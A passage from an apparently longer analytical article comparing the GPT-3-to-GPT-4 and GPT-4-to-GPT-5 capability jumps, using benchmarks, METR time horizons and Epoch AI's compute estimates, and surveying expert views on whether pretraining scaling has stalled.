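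### GPT-3 to GPT-4 against GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI compared the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch calls its method naive. For each jump, it chose benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and hard for the older model, then measured how many percentage points the newer model gained. It found large gains both times.

This procedure makes a large gain likely in both cases, because a benchmark on which the old model scores low leaves the most room to improve. The procedure suits Epoch's aim of capturing how much progress people perceived, but it can't show that the two jumps were equal. For three of the benchmarks, Epoch had no score from the original GPT-4 and used a later version, so it probably understated the gains to GPT-5.

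Comparing the two jumps on the same benchmarks doesn't work either, because the best models now score close to the maximum on the old ones. Alex Wilkins had written in *New Scientist* that the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were often smaller than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked him for examples, he named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, later models could gain at most 13.6 points over GPT-4, a third of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. On HumanEval, GPT-5 scored 93.4%, a gain of 26 points over GPT-4, while GPT-4 had gained 67 points over GPT-3. But GPT-5 cut the failure rate to a fifth of GPT-4's, while GPT-4 had cut it to a third of GPT-3's.

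METR's time horizons avoid the problem because they have no maximum score. Epoch reports a 36-fold gain in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the horizon doubled about every six and a half months in the first period and slightly faster in the second. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, a 60-fold gain. The gain would be about 50-fold if a correction in March lowered GPT-5's figure by the maximum of 20%.

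Overall progress therefore didn't slow down much, if at all. But this isn't evidence about pretraining, because GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Where the compute went after GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses rough figures to explain the reversal. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain. Epoch warns that the tenfold reduction is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

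OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitors were gaining on it, and the work would have taken too much time and too many experiments. Epoch also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If so, OpenAI first planned to match the GPT-4 jump with a larger pretraining run, then gave the GPT-5 name to a different model.

Other very large runs give no clearer evidence. Epoch reports that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat rivals' best models. Transformer describes xAI's Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any other model, yet not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result without its competitors' better algorithms. Epoch estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after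 GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so there have been few chances to test a large increase.

A shortage of chips is part of the reason. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 50 times GPT-4's training compute, would have used at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. You expects no pretraining run of that size until 2027. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would nevertheless use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

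OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but high scores can't show whether the prediction was right or whether a larger pretraining run produced them. Scores on older tests have also become uninformative again. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists three models above 96% at the start of September, on the test where GPT-4.5 scored 38%. These models went through both pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning, and their scores reflect the combined effect.

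Properly repeating the GPT-4 result would require a loss forecast from small models, the large model's loss, and the compute used to train it. Connecting these with ability would also require the base model's scores. OpenAI published none of this for GPT-4.5, so less is public about the second test of its forecasts than about the first. Epoch also points out that when a large model generates training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's.

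### What people conclude from the GPT-4 jump

Defenders of scaling treat the jump as part of a continuing trend. In 2024, Aschenbrenner used the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as his main evidence that another such jump would follow by 2027. Chen offered GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Bob McGrew, Chen's predecessor as OpenAI's chief research officer, took a more moderate position that month. He wrote that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025", since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was better on most problems. But he expected companies to return to pretraining once the easy gains from reasoning ran out and each further improvement there also required multiplying the compute.

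The best-known doubter of further scaling is Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who helped build GPT-4 as the company's chief scientist. He told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At NeurIPS that December, he said that pretraining as people knew it "will unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

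Sutskever agrees that pretraining gave predictable gains while it lasted, and said companies liked it because they could spend money on a larger run with little risk. He argues that the conditions behind GPT-4, above all a large stock of unused text, won't recur. He and Chen both had commercial reasons for their views. Sutskever had left OpenAI to found a company with much less compute, and Chen was promoting a new product. OpenAI's remarks about data partly support Sutskever, although they describe a limit on some data, not a plateau.

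Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown, made a similar case in the *New Yorker* article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in August 2025, days after GPT-5's release. He argued that the leaps up to GPT-4 had persuaded the industry that scaling would keep producing them, and that when it stopped doing so, companies turned to post-training as a substitute. He compared post-training to tuning up a car, which makes it faster without turning it into a better kind of car.

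Newport's history of pretraining fits what happened to GPT-4.5. His claim that post-training adds only minor improvements fits less well, because GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but had more than four times its time horizon. Obsolete objects that articles like his compare GPT-5 with rivals a few months old and GPT-4 with much older technology. It adds that GPT-4 had an unusual advantage because the public had only recently first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 was already about a year behind what OpenAI could build. Part of the surprise in March 2023 therefore came from the timing of releases, which scaling laws don't describe.

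Toby Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, accepts that post-training brought large gains but doubts that more training compute can sustain them. He argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly and helps mostly by letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. Since growth in pretraining compute has also stalled, he expects slower progress from compute than earlier trends implied. McGrew would agree that reinforcement learning will reach diminishing returns, but they differ on whether pretraining will then be worth the money again. The best evidence would be a pretraining run several times larger than GPT-4.5's, with its loss and compute published.
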